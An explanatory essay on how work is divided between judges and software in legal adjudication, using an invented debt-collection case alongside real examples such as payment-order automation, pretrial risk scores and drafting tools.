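# Shared Decisions: Human and Machine Judgement in Legal Adjudication

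## What lies between a human judge and an automated ruling?

Adjudication means deciding a particular person's legal rights or duties by applying law to facts. Courts, tribunals and government agencies all do it, and the decision a court or tribunal issues at the end is its ruling. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but programs now do parts of it. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to come back for trial, while others check a file against a list of legal requirements, summarise evidence or draft text for a judge to sign. A decision aid is any program whose output a human decision-maker sees before deciding.

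A wide range of arrangements lies between a judge who works unaided and a ruling that no person sees. They differ mostly in who does which part of the work, so it helps to look at the parts first.

### One debt claim, from filing to signature

Suppose that Maria Ortega, who lives in Los Angeles, stopped paying her credit card in 2021. The bank wrote the debt off and sold it to a debt buyer, Harrow Receivables, which buys unpaid debts and collects them for itself. Ortega and Harrow are invented, but the rules that govern their case are real and come from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study done with judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

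On 10 February 2025 Harrow files a complaint for $2,350. In such a suit, according to *Racial Disparities in Debt Collection* (2019), the defendant usually receives a summons with a deadline for a formal answer, and the court sets a trial date if she files one. Ortega files nothing, which is normal. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court, according to Worledge and colleagues. Harrow then asks for a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. Ortega's silence is not enough for Harrow to win, because Harrow's papers must still meet certain requirements under California law.

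At intake, a clerk logs the request, notes that the claimant is a debt buyer and sends the file to a reviewer. Such files average about 55 pages, some of them scanned images, and the staff attorneys who check them have about four minutes for each file.

The next step is to establish the facts. Harrow's lawyers wrote in the complaint that Ortega last paid on 12 March 2021. The card statement in the file shows a $40 payment on 12 January and a $29 "credit adjustment" on 12 March, which is the bank's reversal of its own late fee. A careful reader would conclude that Ortega last paid in January.

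The reviewer also has to choose the rule. A claim like this one must reach the court within four years of the last payment. Harrow must also show that Ortega agreed to the debt, what the balance was when the bank wrote it off, her last known address and every owner of the debt since the bank. It must include a sworn declaration from someone who knows the records. Applying the time limit then takes only counting. Four years from 12 January 2021 ended on 12 January 2025, so Harrow filed 29 days late. If the March date had been right, Harrow would have filed with a month to spare.

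The remedy depends on that answer. If the January date applies, the judge refuses the request. If the March date had applied, she would have had to check the amount, because Harrow requests $2,610 and a claimant may not ask for more at this stage than it asked for in the complaint. She would have granted only the lower amount. Both kinds of defect occur in practice. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

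Someone then writes out the reasons, and the judge signs. In practice, people return to earlier steps. For example, a reviewer who knows about the four-year limit will go back to the file and look for dates. But the steps can be done separately, and a program could do any one of them.

| Step | What a program could do in Ortega's case |
|---|---|
| Intake | Sort the request by type and assign it to a reviewer |
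| Reading the file | Turn the scans into text and pick out the pages about payments |
| Finding the facts | Extract the January and March entries, or propose one as the last payment |
| Choosing the rule | Retrieve the statute sections on debt buyers |
| Applying the rule | Count the days and mark the time limit as met or not met |
| Choosing the remedy | Compare the two sums and propose the lower one |
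| Writing reasons | Draft the explanation |
| Signing | Enter the ruling in the court's record without a signature |

A person could do the work in any row instead, in any combination. A clerk might read the file and type two dates into a simple program that compares them, or the program might read the file and the clerk compare the dates. In the system that Worledge and colleagues built, a program finds the relevant pages, extracts passages and proposes whether Harrow has met each requirement, and court staff and judges decide. Lawyers and court staff chose the rule earlier, when they wrote the list of requirements before the program processed any file.

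Even the first row, the allocation of cases, can affect the result. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former part-time judge in the English Crown Court, treats allocation as an administrative use of AI, but points out that sending a case to a judge with particular expertise or biases could influence how it ends. The last row differs in kind from the others. The legal theorist Hildebrandt (2023) distinguishes systems whose own output has legal effect from technologies that influence a person whose decision does. If a program does everything in the table except sign, Ortega's legal position still depends on a human act.

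### Predicting an event and judging what the law requires

Unlike Ortega's case, many legal decisions depend on predictions. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether he will come back to court and whether the police will arrest him again in the meantime. Some programs used in adjudication make forecasts like these and others draw legal conclusions, and the two need different kinds of checking.

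*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) uses a few symbols to describe how programs and judges make predictions. Let Y be the event being predicted, such as a missed court date. A program predicts Y from recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history, so its prediction is f(X), where f is the formula that turns the facts into an estimate. A judge uses the same facts plus information that nobody recorded as data (U), such as remorse, and the judge's prediction is also affected by noise (ε), such as fatigue. That prediction is written g(X, U, ε). The decision, D, is separate from both predictions because a judge may also weigh other aims when deciding, such as deterrence or retribution.

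Turning a probability into a decision requires a choice that no data can settle. If a defendant has a 35% chance of a new arrest, someone has to decide whether that is "high". A lower threshold puts more harmless people in the high group, and a higher one misses more of those who will offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and that seems plainly right, since it depends on which error one would rather make.

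If a judge releases a defendant, a forecast of whether he will return to court can be checked within a few months, though it can never be checked if she detains him. No later event will settle whether a reversed late fee is a "payment"; only the statute, earlier rulings and argument can. Worledge and colleagues therefore had to build their own standard of correctness. Three law students independently applied written guidelines to each file, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct. Before that vote, pairs of students had always agreed on whether the file showed an agreement to the debt, and had agreed in 88% of cases on the last payment date and the time limit.

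A program trained on past rulings to avoid this work would predict what judges do rather than determine what the law requires. In a random sample of 92 default judgment requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had refused none of the 92 on the grounds they studied. A program that always answered "granted" would have matched the court on those grounds in every case, yet been wrong about the law in six.

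Writing the law directly into software is difficult because someone must first decide what the rule means, even for speed limits, which are about as clear as rules get. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, recounts an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues had groups of programmers automate speed limit enforcement, some coding the letter of the law and others its intent. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether to ticket minor infractions and when several speed readings made up one violation. For the same driving, the "letter" programs issued about 498 tickets on average and the "intent" programs 1.5. The "letter" programs also differed widely from one another, with a standard deviation of about 453 tickets.

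### How a points score and a language model produce their outputs

A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, which several American states and many counties use before trial, is a convenient example because its whole method is public. It produces separate results for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. For missed court dates it uses four facts, with points that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out as follows. (The organisation supports courts that use the tool.)

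| Fact in the defendant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| A charge already pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A man with a pending charge, an old conviction and one hearing that he missed last year has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. A second table converts points to a score from 1 to 6, and his 4 points give a score of 4. Without the conviction he would have 3 points and the same score. With a second recent missed hearing he would have 6 points and a score of 5.

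The tool's developers derived the points from roughly 750,000 past cases in about 300 jurisdictions, looking for the facts that best predicted each outcome. According to a fact sheet on the tool from Stanford Law School (2019), the points are based on odds ratios from a logistic regression. An odds ratio is how many times greater the odds of an event are for people with a given fact in their record than for otherwise similar people without it. The developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier. The man's 4 therefore reflects how people with records like his behaved. It does not mean a 4-in-6 chance of anything, and it includes nothing about him beyond those four facts.

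Before the machine calculates that 4, staff search the records and decide what counts. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed hearing scores no points if the defendant was in jail at the time, or if the court withdrew its warrant the same day. The machine does only the arithmetic, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) forbids anyone to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid human error.

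The score is also not a recommendation, meaning an output that points to one outcome, such as "release". Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the tool recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials write a separate table, the release conditions matrix, which matches scores to suggested conditions of release. Any suggestion the judge sees next to the 4 comes from those officials.

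A language model is a system trained on text that can summarise a file, answer questions about it or draft a ruling. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, explains that such models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Given a question, the model computes how probable each possible next fragment is, adds one, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete. The guidance warns judges that the result is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. In Ortega's file, the complaint gives the March date in a clear sentence, while the January payment is one line in a table, and a fluent answer could contain either.

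Developers can also add other software around the model to keep its answers based on the case file. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built first converts the papers to text, page by page. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match the question. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then copies out the relevant quotes and tables. An ordinary text search checks each one against the original papers and discards any it cannot find. Finally, the model writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages.

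That text search is a good safeguard against invented quotations. It helps Ortega less, because both entries on her statement are genuine. Her case depends on what the March entry means, which a matching quotation cannot establish.

### What reaches the person who decides

A human in the loop is a person who must act on each machine output before it takes effect, as the judge who signs Ortega's ruling does. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a broader definition that covers anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, and it deliberately does not require the person to be effective. The paper also shows that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If an elevator's task is to move between floors on request, it has no human in the loop, since it no longer has an operator. If the task includes choosing the floor,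 the passenger is in the loop and does most of the deciding. Likewise, a program that marks the time limit as met does that step with no human in the loop, though the ruling as a whole has one.

The person in the loop uses the machine through an interface, which includes the screen, the wording and scale of the output, the order and timing in which information appears, any explanation, and the means of disagreeing. In the Los Angeles study, reviewers saw a recommendation, a short explanation and supporting quotes, with a link to the page and two buttons for their own answer. The *PSA Scoring App*, software for the Public Safety Assessment, puts the defendant's results into a report and links them to the local matrix.

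Small choices in how a tool reports risk can make a large difference to what a judge sees. For new violent arrests, the Public Safety Assessment also computes a score from 1 to 6, but it reports only whether there is a "violence flag", which appears at scores of 4 and above. The flag therefore separates defendants who score 3 from those who score 4, but not those who score 1 from those who score 3. The judge can still inspect the underlying facts, since the report must list them.

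Suppose the program marks Ortega's time limit as "Satisfied" based on the March date, and the judge signs a ruling against her for $2,350. This raises the three central questions of the subject. The first is which steps the program did, which the judge did, and which the lawyers had settled when they wrote the list of requirements. The second is who can be said to have decided that Ortega owes the money, given that the judge signed the ruling but the program picked the date. The law has its own tests for this. The third is what happened when the program passed its result to the judge, which depends on whether the January payment was on her screen, whether she had time to open the statement, and how much trouble it would have been to press the other button.

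## How is the work divided in the systems that exist?

Maria Ortega's case in Los Angeles ends only when a judge signs something, so Harrow gets nothing if the judge doesn't act. In some other systems, the program's output takes effect unless a person steps in. The division of work therefore depends on which steps a program does, and also on who acts first, whose output stands if nobody objects, and who can overrule it. The systems that courts and agencies have built or planned fall into five arrangements based on those last three points.

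### The program issues the order and the debtor must object

Estonia owes its reputation for automated judging largely to one news story. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) relayed a report in the magazine *Wired* that, by March 2019, the Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* added that the system would analyse the documents and decide claims of less than €7,000, and that parties could appeal to a human judge.

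Three years later, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and wrote that the public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition".

Estonia has a payment order procedure, a fast track for money claims that the debtor does not contest. In 2022 the department that runs it handled about half of the country's civil cases. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* page on Estonia sets out the steps. A creditor who claims up to €8,000 files a petition online, briefly describing the facts and the evidence he could produce in a lawsuit. He does not have to attach the evidence. The court then sends the debtor a proposal to pay. She has 15 days to object, or 30 if the papers go abroad, and does not have to give reasons. If she objects, the claim normally continues as an ordinary lawsuit. If she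 neither pays nor objects, the court issues a payment order for the whole amount. She can still appeal within another 15 days, but only on narrow grounds, such as that the papers reached her late through no fault of her own or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

At the time of the denial, court officials ran this procedure with software that tracked deadlines, generated all the documents and sent them out, with no signature required. The ministry wanted to automate the rest. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), by March 2026 software was issuing the orders automatically from the information the parties supplied, while people still decided whether the court had jurisdiction and checked that the papers had reached the debtor, among other tasks. Creditors can enforce the orders like judgments. The official description of the procedure does not expressly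 tell the parties that the first decision is semi-automated.

The denial and the automation are compatible because the payment order software bases its orders on the debtor's failure to respond. It does not read documents and work out who is right, as the robot judge of 2019 was supposed to do.

Germany uses the same idea on a larger scale. According to the European e-Justice Portal's page on Germany, courts in every federal state automate payment orders, and the procedure has no upper limit on the amount claimed. The creditor fills in a form and attaches no evidence, and the court does not examine whether the claim is justified. The debtor has two weeks to oppose the order. After that, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which is equivalent to a provisionally enforceable default judgment, and the debtor has two more weeks to object. Cases that need manual processing go to a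 *Rechtspfleger*, whom Šijanski and Barber describe as a senior court officer with a legal education who is not a judge.

If Harrow had brought its claim under the German procedure, it would not have had to send Ortega's card statement, so nobody at the court would have opened it. The January payment would have mattered only if she had objected. Few debt defendants in Los Angeles respond. German and Estonian debtors can object by returning a form, which is easier than filing a formal answer to a lawsuit, so more of them may do it, but the safeguard does not protect debtors who don't object.

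ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that Estonian courts agreed to stop using the expedited payment order procedure for consumer credit claims for the time being. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that a court in a consumer credit dispute must check whether the lender lent responsibly, and that the procedure does not let it compare the facts with the evidence. The head of Bigbank, a lender, replied that her bank always checks borrowers, and that in the past customers were responsible for giving accurate information. Germany addresses part of the problem with a fixed rule that bars payment orders for consumer credit at more than 12 percentage points above the base rate.

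Every one of these claims contained a legal question that the procedure gave nobody a chance to ask, even though the loans had seemed ideal for automation because the sums were small, the contracts were standard and nobody had objected. The pressure to automate remains, since first-instance civil cases in Estonia now take on average 34% longer than in 2020, according to ERR's *Eelnõu üritab venima kippuvat kohtupidamist kiiremaks muuta*, an article on a government bill to speed up the courts. The bill also covers payment orders, but a representative of the Estonian Banking Association told committees of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, that it was not clear enough how the procedure should change.

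### The program recommends and the judge decides

When courts use pretrial risk scores, the judge decides what effect the scores have. With the Public Safety Assessment, the judge receives the scores and the conditions that the local matrix suggests, hears the prosecution and the defence, and makes an order. The Los Angeles default judgment assistant works the same way, except that its output is a legal conclusion rather than a forecast.

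*Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, says that a judge in this position can override an output, disregard it or defer to it. Overriding and disregarding are easy to confuse. A judge who overrides a suggestion of release has considered it and decided otherwise, while one who disregards it decides as if the report were not there and may well reach the same result as the matrix. The court record can look the same in all three cases, which can make it harder to measure how much judges follow such scores.

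The score has no legal force, so nobody needs to overturn it. The parties can argue against it at the hearing, and a higher court can review the judge's order. If nobody acts, no recommendation takes effect. Delay still harms a defendant in custody, who stays there until somebody decides.

### The program drafts and a person signs

In 2017 the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires began developing a program called Prometea with a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires. The office writes legal opinions for the city's highest court, many of them in repetitive cases such as claims for housing assistance. A staff member enters the case number, and Prometea retrieves the earlier decisions in the case, compares them with past cases and selects the model opinion that fits. It prompts the staff member for any missing details and fills in the draft. A prosecutor then reads the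 draft, changes it if necessary and signs it, and the court decides whether to follow the opinion.

The prosecutors and the judges can therefore each stop a bad draft. Accounts that call Prometea an automated judge leave out both groups. Its developers reported that it picked the right solution in 96% of cases and cut the time for 1,000 housing opinions from 174 working days to 45. Neither figure measures how closely the prosecutors read what they signed. Colombia's Constitutional Court later adapted the idea in a more limited system, PretorIA, which labels and sorts petitions but does not draft rulings.

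Nevada planned to have a language model draft the rulings themselves in unemployment appeals. When the state refuses someone unemployment benefits, the person can appeal to a referee, an official who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state's employment department contracted with Google for a system that would draft the ruling from the hearing transcript and case documents. The referee would check the draft, edit it and issue it. Officials expected the writing to take as little as five minutes in some cases instead of several hours. The contract establishes that Nevada meant to build the system, but not that any referee has used it to make a ruling.

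Even if referees never used it, the plan shows why it matters who can overrule a draft. A claimant who loses before the referee can go to a board of review and then to a court. The court can correct legal errors much more easily than factual ones, because Nevada law requires it to accept the agency's findings of fact if evidence supports them. So if the model subtly misstated a claimant's account of why she left her job, someone inside the agency would have to notice.

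### The judge decides and the program warns

In some Chinese courts, the judge prepares a decision first, and a program then compares it with other judges' decisions. In a criminal case the program extracts facts from the file, such as the offence, the sum stolen and any earlier convictions. It finds past cases with similar facts and works out the usual range of sentences. If the judge's sentence falls well outside that range, the program displays a warning. The judge can change the sentence or keep it, and in some courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors.

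These warnings are part of a larger set of tools. In the yearbook of the Estonian courts, the software company Net Group describes Intelligent Trial 1.0, a system from the high court of Hebei province. It digitises files, classifies documents, searches for relevant laws and earlier decisions, and generates routine papers such as notices. This help comes before the judge decides, whereas a warning comes afterwards, so the judge has at least formed a view without it.

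In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued an opinion on the use of AI in the courts. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges in making decisions, however far the technology advances. Its results are for reference only, judges remain responsible for their rulings, and users may stop using the tools at any time. The opinion also encourages courts to develop warnings about rulings that depart from the norm. These warnings don't formally bind the judge, but their effect in practice depends a good deal on who else receives them, since a judge who has to justify a departure to a superior has a reason to avoid one.

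Even if no superior ever looked, there would be another difficulty, because the program measures how far a judge departs from other judges, not how far a ruling departs from the law. The Los Angeles court, for instance, had granted some default judgments that it should have refused. A warning program built on its record would probably not have flagged those, and it might well have flagged a judge who refused Harrow's request.

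### The program sorts and people take the hard cases

In the remaining arrangement, programs finish the routine cases and people handle the rest. *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (Wu, 2019) predicts that such hybrids will be the first to replace legal systems staffed only by people. Its main evidence comes from outside the courts, from how Facebook and Twitter control hate speech and other forbidden content.

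On a large platform, software checks posts against the rules and removes some of them without human review. Human moderators review posts that the software cannot classify with confidence, along with complaints from users. A few of the hardest disputes go to a deliberative body. Facebook's review board was a prototype when Wu wrote, and it began taking cases in 2020 as the Oversight Board. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would limit automatic scanning to illegal content and serious violations, and wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones.

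Wu argues that software can make billions of decisions in the time a court needs for one, but that courts have two advantages. The first is that people may accept a decision more readily from a human court, even when the result is the same, though Wu thinks this advantage could fade as it did with booking travel. The second, more lasting advantage is that courts can deal with hard cases, where the boundaries of a rule are unclear, two rules conflict, or enforcing a rule would offend some other principle. A program that simply follows the rules will produce absurd results in such cases.

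He therefore advises courts to automate routine matters and keep judges for the hard cases, which runs against much of current practice. He thinks using software for bail and sentencing, which have enormous effects on people's lives, is "exactly backward". He also acknowledges that his scheme could fail by becoming a rigid system that keeps a few humans only to appear legitimate.

That advice works only if someone can tell which cases are hard. Wu gives this job to people too, at least in part, but they can't pick out the hard cases without looking at the easy ones. Ortega's case would go into the routine pile because it involves a small debt, a standard form and a defendant who did not respond, and the complaint gives a clear date for the last payment. It becomes hard only when someone opens the statement and sees that the March entry is a reversed fee. The Estonian loan claims had the same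 feature. When software wrongly removes a post, the author may complain, but many debtors never say anything.

German courts have built tools for mass claims, which are thousands of nearly identical lawsuits. The higher regional court in Stuttgart developed OLGA for appeals over diesel emissions. OLGA groups the cases by features such as engine type so that judges can deal with similar ones together. The local court in Frankfurt tested Frauke on claims by airline passengers. Frauke extracts details such as the flight and the length of the delay, and helps the judge assemble a ruling from standard passages. Lower Saxony's Maki project is intended to ease the handling of mass proceedings and support the legal analysis of files and submissions, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*.

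None of these tools does quite what Wu has in mind, because a judge still decides the easy cases as well as the hard ones. According to heise online, the German government holds that the constitution requires a human to make the final decision in every legal dispute and answer for it personally, and that AI may only assist. Automated payment orders fit that position only if an unopposed claim is not yet a dispute. The German procedure seems to be based on that assumption, since a debtor's timely objection blocks enforcement and either side can then take the case to ordinary litigation.

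### From organising files to full drafts

Court tools can be ranked by how much of the judge's own work they do. This ranking does not follow the five arrangements, because two tools in the same arrangement can differ greatly in how much of that work they do.

Tools at the lowest level handle the work before and after the decision. They take in filings, answer the public's questions about procedure, put a judge's text into the right template or remove names from rulings before publication. Estonia's Krat, which removes names, misidentified names and addresses at first, and court staff had to check its work. Tools at the next level organise material during the case. They turn scans into searchable text, pull out data or transcribe hearings. Salme, the Estonian courts' transcription program, is reportedly about 92% accurate, and clerks correct the text where necessary. A wrong word can affect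 a ruling, but anyone who doubts the transcript can listen to the recording.

The next task is summarising, where the program begins to affect the substance of the case. A summary has to leave things out, so the program selects what the judge will read. A summary of Harrow's file could mention the March credit and omit the January payment without saying anything false. In its digital case file system, Estonia is testing an assistant that summarises one document at a time.

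Tools that produce information the judge did not have rank above summaries. They find similar cases or predict an event, as a risk score does. Some proposed tools would even detect lies from a witness's facial expressions. Tools that answer a question about the particular case, such as whether Harrow filed within four years, rank higher still. Tools that draft the full ruling are at the top, and some American courts are piloting these with the company Learned Hand. A program could even offer several drafts and recommend the one least likely to fail on appeal. The judge might rewrite such a draft completely or sign it as it is.

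Estonia's plan for its courts up to 2030 moves roughly up this scale. The first phase covers translation, transcription, anonymisation and some help with drafting. In the second, AI would summarise materials, analyse evidence, manage simpler procedures and prepare draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility throughout. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice also quotes the country's chief justice, Villu Kõve, who went further in 2020. He did not rule out AI settling some standard matters where the law leaves no discretion, with people involved only in disputes or appeals. That would be close to the arrangement Estonia already has for payment orders.

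| Arrangement | Who acts first | What stands if nobody objects or acts | Who can overrule | Example and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program issues, person objects | Program, on the creditor's claim | The program's order | The debtor by objecting in time; later a court, on limited grounds | Payment orders: automated in Germany, semi-automated in Estonia |
| Program recommends, judge decides | Program, using facts that staff enter | No recommendation takes effect | The judge; then a higher court | Public Safety Assessment: in use in several American states |
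| Program drafts, person signs | Program | Nothing, until someone signs | The signer; then a court or review body | Prometea: developed from 2017; Nevada appeals: planned in 2024 |
| Judge decides, program warns | Judge | The judge's decision | The judge may revise; a higher court may reverse | Sentencing warnings: in some Chinese courts |
| Program sorts, people take hard cases | Program | The program's result in routine cases | Human reviewers, usually after a complaint | Platform moderation: in use; German court tools sort, but judges decide every case |

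## Why is it hard to say which of the two decided?

The signature on Ortega's ruling shows which judge issued it, but not who worked out that Ortega owes the money. By the time the judge signs, the result may already depend on which facts reached her and on choices that designers made years earlier, so we can't count everything before the signature as help and only the signature as the decision. The judge's written reasons may not reveal what persuaded her, and judges were signing other people's work long before they had software to help them.

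### Finding the facts already involves the law

Lawyers often describe a ruling as two steps, establishing what happened and then applying the law, but each step depends on the other. This blurs the boundary between the two even if a program does the first and a judge the second. A file contains far more facts than matter, and nobody can pick out the ones that do without some view of the law. Ortega's $40 payment in January is one line on a card statement. It matters only because of the four-year time limit, and a reader who didn't have that limit in mind would pass over it. The facts also determine which law is relevant. A reviewer has to learn from the file that Harrow is a debt buyer before knowing which requirements to check.

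A program that summarises the file has to separate what matters from what doesn't, so its output depends on some view of the law, even if nobody wrote that view down. Suppose the summary includes the March credit but leaves out the January payment. The judge picks the correct time limit, counts from the March date, finds the claim in time, and signs. She did every legal step herself and made no legal mistake, but Ortega had already lost when the summary left out the January payment.

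A recommendation can also affect how a judge reads the file itself. *First the Hunch, Then the Law*, an essay from the law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, describes research on coherence-based reasoning, in which the evidence for a judge's tentative conclusion starts to look stronger to her and the evidence against it weaker. A judge who has just seen "Satisfied" next to the time limit may take the $29 "credit adjustment" for a payment, when she would otherwise have recognised it as a reversed fee. The essay is a secondary account and concerns judges' own hunches, so it is only suggestive here, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on where the tentative conclusion came from.

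### Choices that designers make in advance

People do some of the deciding before there is a case. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq argued that a purely machine decision did not yet exist. People choose the type of model, select and label the data it learns from, adjust it when the results are poor, and maintain it once it is running.

Several of those choices are effectively legal decisions. Building the Public Safety Assessment required a definition of "risk", and the definition included a new arrest. An arrest is not a conviction, and it depends on the police as well as the defendant. Huq notes the concern that past arrest data will perpetuate officers' assumptions about race and crime. A legislature could debate whether a judge may detain someone because the police are likely to arrest him again, but developers answer part of that question without a debate when they choose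 which outcome to predict.

Other people choose which scores count as "high". Suppose that officials in one county suggest supervision for scores of 4 and above, while officials in the next county start at 5. If a man scores 4, the first county would suggest supervision and the second would not. Either judge may decide otherwise, but officials who never met the man have settled which outcome will look normal.

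Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A judge who focuses mainly on the score is asking about people with similar records, but she has to decide whether this man will come back. She can't easily undo the choices about what to count at a hearing, where she sees only the resulting score. *Judges-in-the-loop?* concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support systems is too big a task for judges alone.

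Huq rejects the view that people decide everything because they built the program. Every decision would then count as human, and a right to a human decision would have no content. He suggests that people who demand a human decision want a person to come in after the program has produced its result in the particular case. He also asks why this timing should matter, and finds no general justification for such a right. The timing matters in Ortega's case, at least, because the lawyers who wrote the list of requirements finished before her file existed and so could not have considered her January payment.

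### Written reasons may not reveal what produced the result

A judge's written reasons may not show what the judge relied on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, which the researchers had changed slightly. They independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The rates at which judges upheld the decision under appeal differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

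Taken at face value, the judges' written reasons discussed something that hadn't influenced them and omitted what had. They need not have been dishonest, since people are poor at identifying what caused their own conclusions. But Spamann and Klöhn tested only 32 judges, or about 16 for each defendant if the groups were equal. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a later experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. It found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the outcome, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Irrelevant sympathies may therefore often have less effect than the first experiment suggests, but neither experiment supports treating a judge's reasons as a record of what caused her ruling.

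Reasons are useful even when they are written after the decision. According to Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, the work of writing reasons and the accountability that follows are expected to make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law. A judge who cannot find a lawful reason for a result may have to give it up. But written reasons don't show where the result came from, because in many cases a competent lawyer could justify more than one. For example, a judge could write that the statement shows a credit on 12 March 2021, that the complaint describes it as a payment, and that nobody has disputed this. She could write the same sentences after studying the statement or after glancing at the word "Satisfied".

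*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. If so, a ruling in a judge's name will seem well explained even when her reasons leave out the program's part in it, and readers may be slow to suspect the omission.

### How far the comparison with clerks holds

A defender of decision aids can point out that this is not new, since judges have long relied on clerks and staff attorneys to read files, summarise them and draft text. The Los Angeles judge who signs a default judgment depends on what a staff attorney noticed in a few minutes. A human reviewer who missed the January payment would have harmed Ortega in the same way as the program.

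Outsiders have never been able to tell from a ruling who in the judge's chambers did what. In the American federal courts of appeals, for example, vague guidelines leave judges and their staff a great deal of discretion over which decisions to publish, and the courts give no reasons for their choices (Varsava, 2024). The objection that software hides the division of labour therefore also applies to judges working with human staff.

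The comparison with a clerk is less useful as reassurance. A judge can ask a clerk why the memo did not mention January, and the clerk can usually give a useful explanation, such as that she thought the entry was a fee. A language model will also answer, but its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the summary. A judge who works with the same clerk for a year also learns which mistakes the clerk tends to make. The judge has less chance of learning this about a program if its supplier changes it from month to month.

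A bigger difference between a clerk and a program is scale. A clerk who wrongly treats reversed fees as payments affects one judge's cases, and the clerk in the next office may not make the same mistake. A program with the same fault will repeat the error in every courtroom that uses it. In *The fully automated court decision is an illusion*, the German lawyer Nink accepts that a judge's brain is not transparent either, but warns that software can entrench errors and discriminatory tendencies because it affects so many more decisions.

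Huq describes testing an algorithm after the fact by changing its inputs slightly and seeing whether the result changes. A court could delete the March entry from Ortega's file and run the program again. If "Satisfied" became "Not Satisfied", that entry had mattered. Nobody can test a clerk or a judge this way, because they would remember the file from the first reading. The clerk comparison therefore supports using programs for work that someone will check, but it doesn't justify checking them as lightly as a judge checks a clerk she trusts.

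### Who appears to decide, and who can

A person may have no real part in a decision that looks human, or a large part in one that looks automatic. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) separates how a decision looks from whether a person is in the loop. It counts a person as in the loop only if she has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular cases, which excludes the people who designed the system. A judge who signs everything without reading it is out of the loop on this definition, though she would be in it on the broader definition that Crootof and colleagues use.

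They then ask whether a person also appears to be involved. The answers give four combinations.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": an ordinary trial | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk at a counter who cannot depart from the rules |
| **No person appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": an app whose "automatic" scanning is partly done by hidden workers | "Full automation": a lottery |

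A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older version of a thing after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the person is the leftover feature. The article's example is an official at a motor vehicle office who tells a driver that her insurance card must be on paper. Because a person delivers the news, the driver thinks a good argument might help, but the official has no authority to make an exception.

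Faux automation is the opposite mistake. Users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, believed that software was reading their receipts, but contract workers were typing some of them in. Both mistakes can occur in one system. Google's Duplex, an assistant demonstrated in 2018, made phone calls in a voice that people who answered could take for a human's. Its users could also take a human for the software. Google later acknowledged that a human started about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the software began.

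Someone facing a powerless official wastes her effort, while someone who wrongly believes that software decided will blame the software for a reviewer's mistake that more automation might have prevented.

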